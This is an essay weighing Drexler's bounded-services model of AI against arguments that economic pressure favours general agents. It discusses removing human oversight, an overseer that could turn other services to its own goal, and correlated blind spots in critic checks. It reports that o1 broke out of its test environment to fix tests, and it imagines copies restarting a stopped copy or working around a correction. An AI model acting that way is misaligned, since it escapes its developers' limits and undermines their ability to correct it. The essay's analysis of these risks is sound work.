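*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues against relying on "tool AIs", which give people information and leave the actions to them. One economic argument is that human oversight limits speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Human judgement can also become a weakness. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

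Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn more if it can select more pictures of cats to train on. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games never reached.

These are good arguments against purely passive tools, but Drexler's services include agents that act in the world, such as self-driving cars, as long as their tasks are bounded. Choosing which photographs to learn from is an action, and the choosing can stop once the classifier is accurate enough. The essay also notes that an agent can match any tool by declining to act, if it has learned when acting doesn't help. This makes agency useful, but an agent doesn't need a goal that covers the whole future.

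Companies may still want AI systems with broader goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI labs are trying to make their systems more agent-like because users want this and it makes business sense. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Giving a system a bounded task therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use only the methods its developers intended.

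Drexler answers the economic argument by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He accepts that the need for speed may force people to give AI control of tactical decisions in markets and battles. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people can evaluate AI advice about them, so he sees little incentive to hand those decisions over. If a company makes a major decision once a quarter, its directors can spend a day on it and add only about 1% to the quarterly cycle.

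The chess example suggests a problem with this, because people eventually made the decisions worse as well as slower. Ngo expects something similar in business. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no economic reason to keep the executive. It might then merge its narrow systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats, but they disagree about how strong the economic pressure would be. Drexler's argument is persuasive while people can still judge advice well, but much weaker if their changes usually make it worse.

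### When the parts act together

Something also has to run the lamp project by deciding which service works next, noticing that the collection has no car detector, and keeping the work on course for months. Ngo thinks this "overseer" would need broad knowledge and long-term planning. An overseer that pursued its own goal could use every other service to achieve it. Drexler could divide the overseer into bounded services too, but that would again raise the question of whether bounded services could compete with a single planner.

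Drexler accepts that these risks remain under his model. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Advanced services would also make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects people to build AGI unless someone actively prevents it. But he argues that people don't need such agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that the services could help people defend against them.

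Much of that defence relies on independent checks, with some services proposing plans and others looking for faults. If three critics each miss a certain fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if they share the same blind spots, all three could miss it once in 10 cases, so the number of services matters less than how different they are.

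### General models came first

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023, he had acknowledged that this considerably weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still considered the services model a good description of how people use AI, because developers adapt general models to particular roles and connect them to other models and tools.

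Ngo's argument about where the ability would come from has held up better than Drexler's. Many services need the same underlying skills, and developers found it practical to put those skills in one model. But the evidence on agency fits Drexler's view better, because models have gained broad abilities without acting as a single agent. The same model can translate a letter for one person and check a program for another, in separate sessions with no common goal or memory.

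GPT-6 Astra's performance in the ARC-AGI-3 game tu93 gives some support to both sides. The programs that Astra wrote during play are a small example of a service that develops new services. But Astra also chose which programs to write and when to use them, much like Ngo's overseer.

AI research is perhaps the most direct test of Drexler's forecast. OpenAI estimates that its internal research agents succeed much more often at some kinds of work than at others. We would expect such uneven progress if AI automates research one task at a time. However, these are the company's own figures, and because they cover separate tasks, they don't establish whether the agents could also choose what to research and combine the results.

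Groups of agents make it harder to say what counts as one system. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model in separate sessions, each with its own customer, has 1,000 services with the same design. The copies are much closer to a single agent if they share notes, divide up one project and pursue the same goal for months, even though the software is identical and the capability profile may have barely changed.

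A developer could test whether a group of copies behaves like a set of services or like one agent by stopping or correcting one copy and watching the others. Services would carry on with their own tasks, while a single agent would restart the stopped copy or work around the correction. The developer could also plant a fault in one copy's work and ask the others to review it. If they overlook the fault because they share a weakness, consulting them separately offers little of the protection Drexler hoped for.
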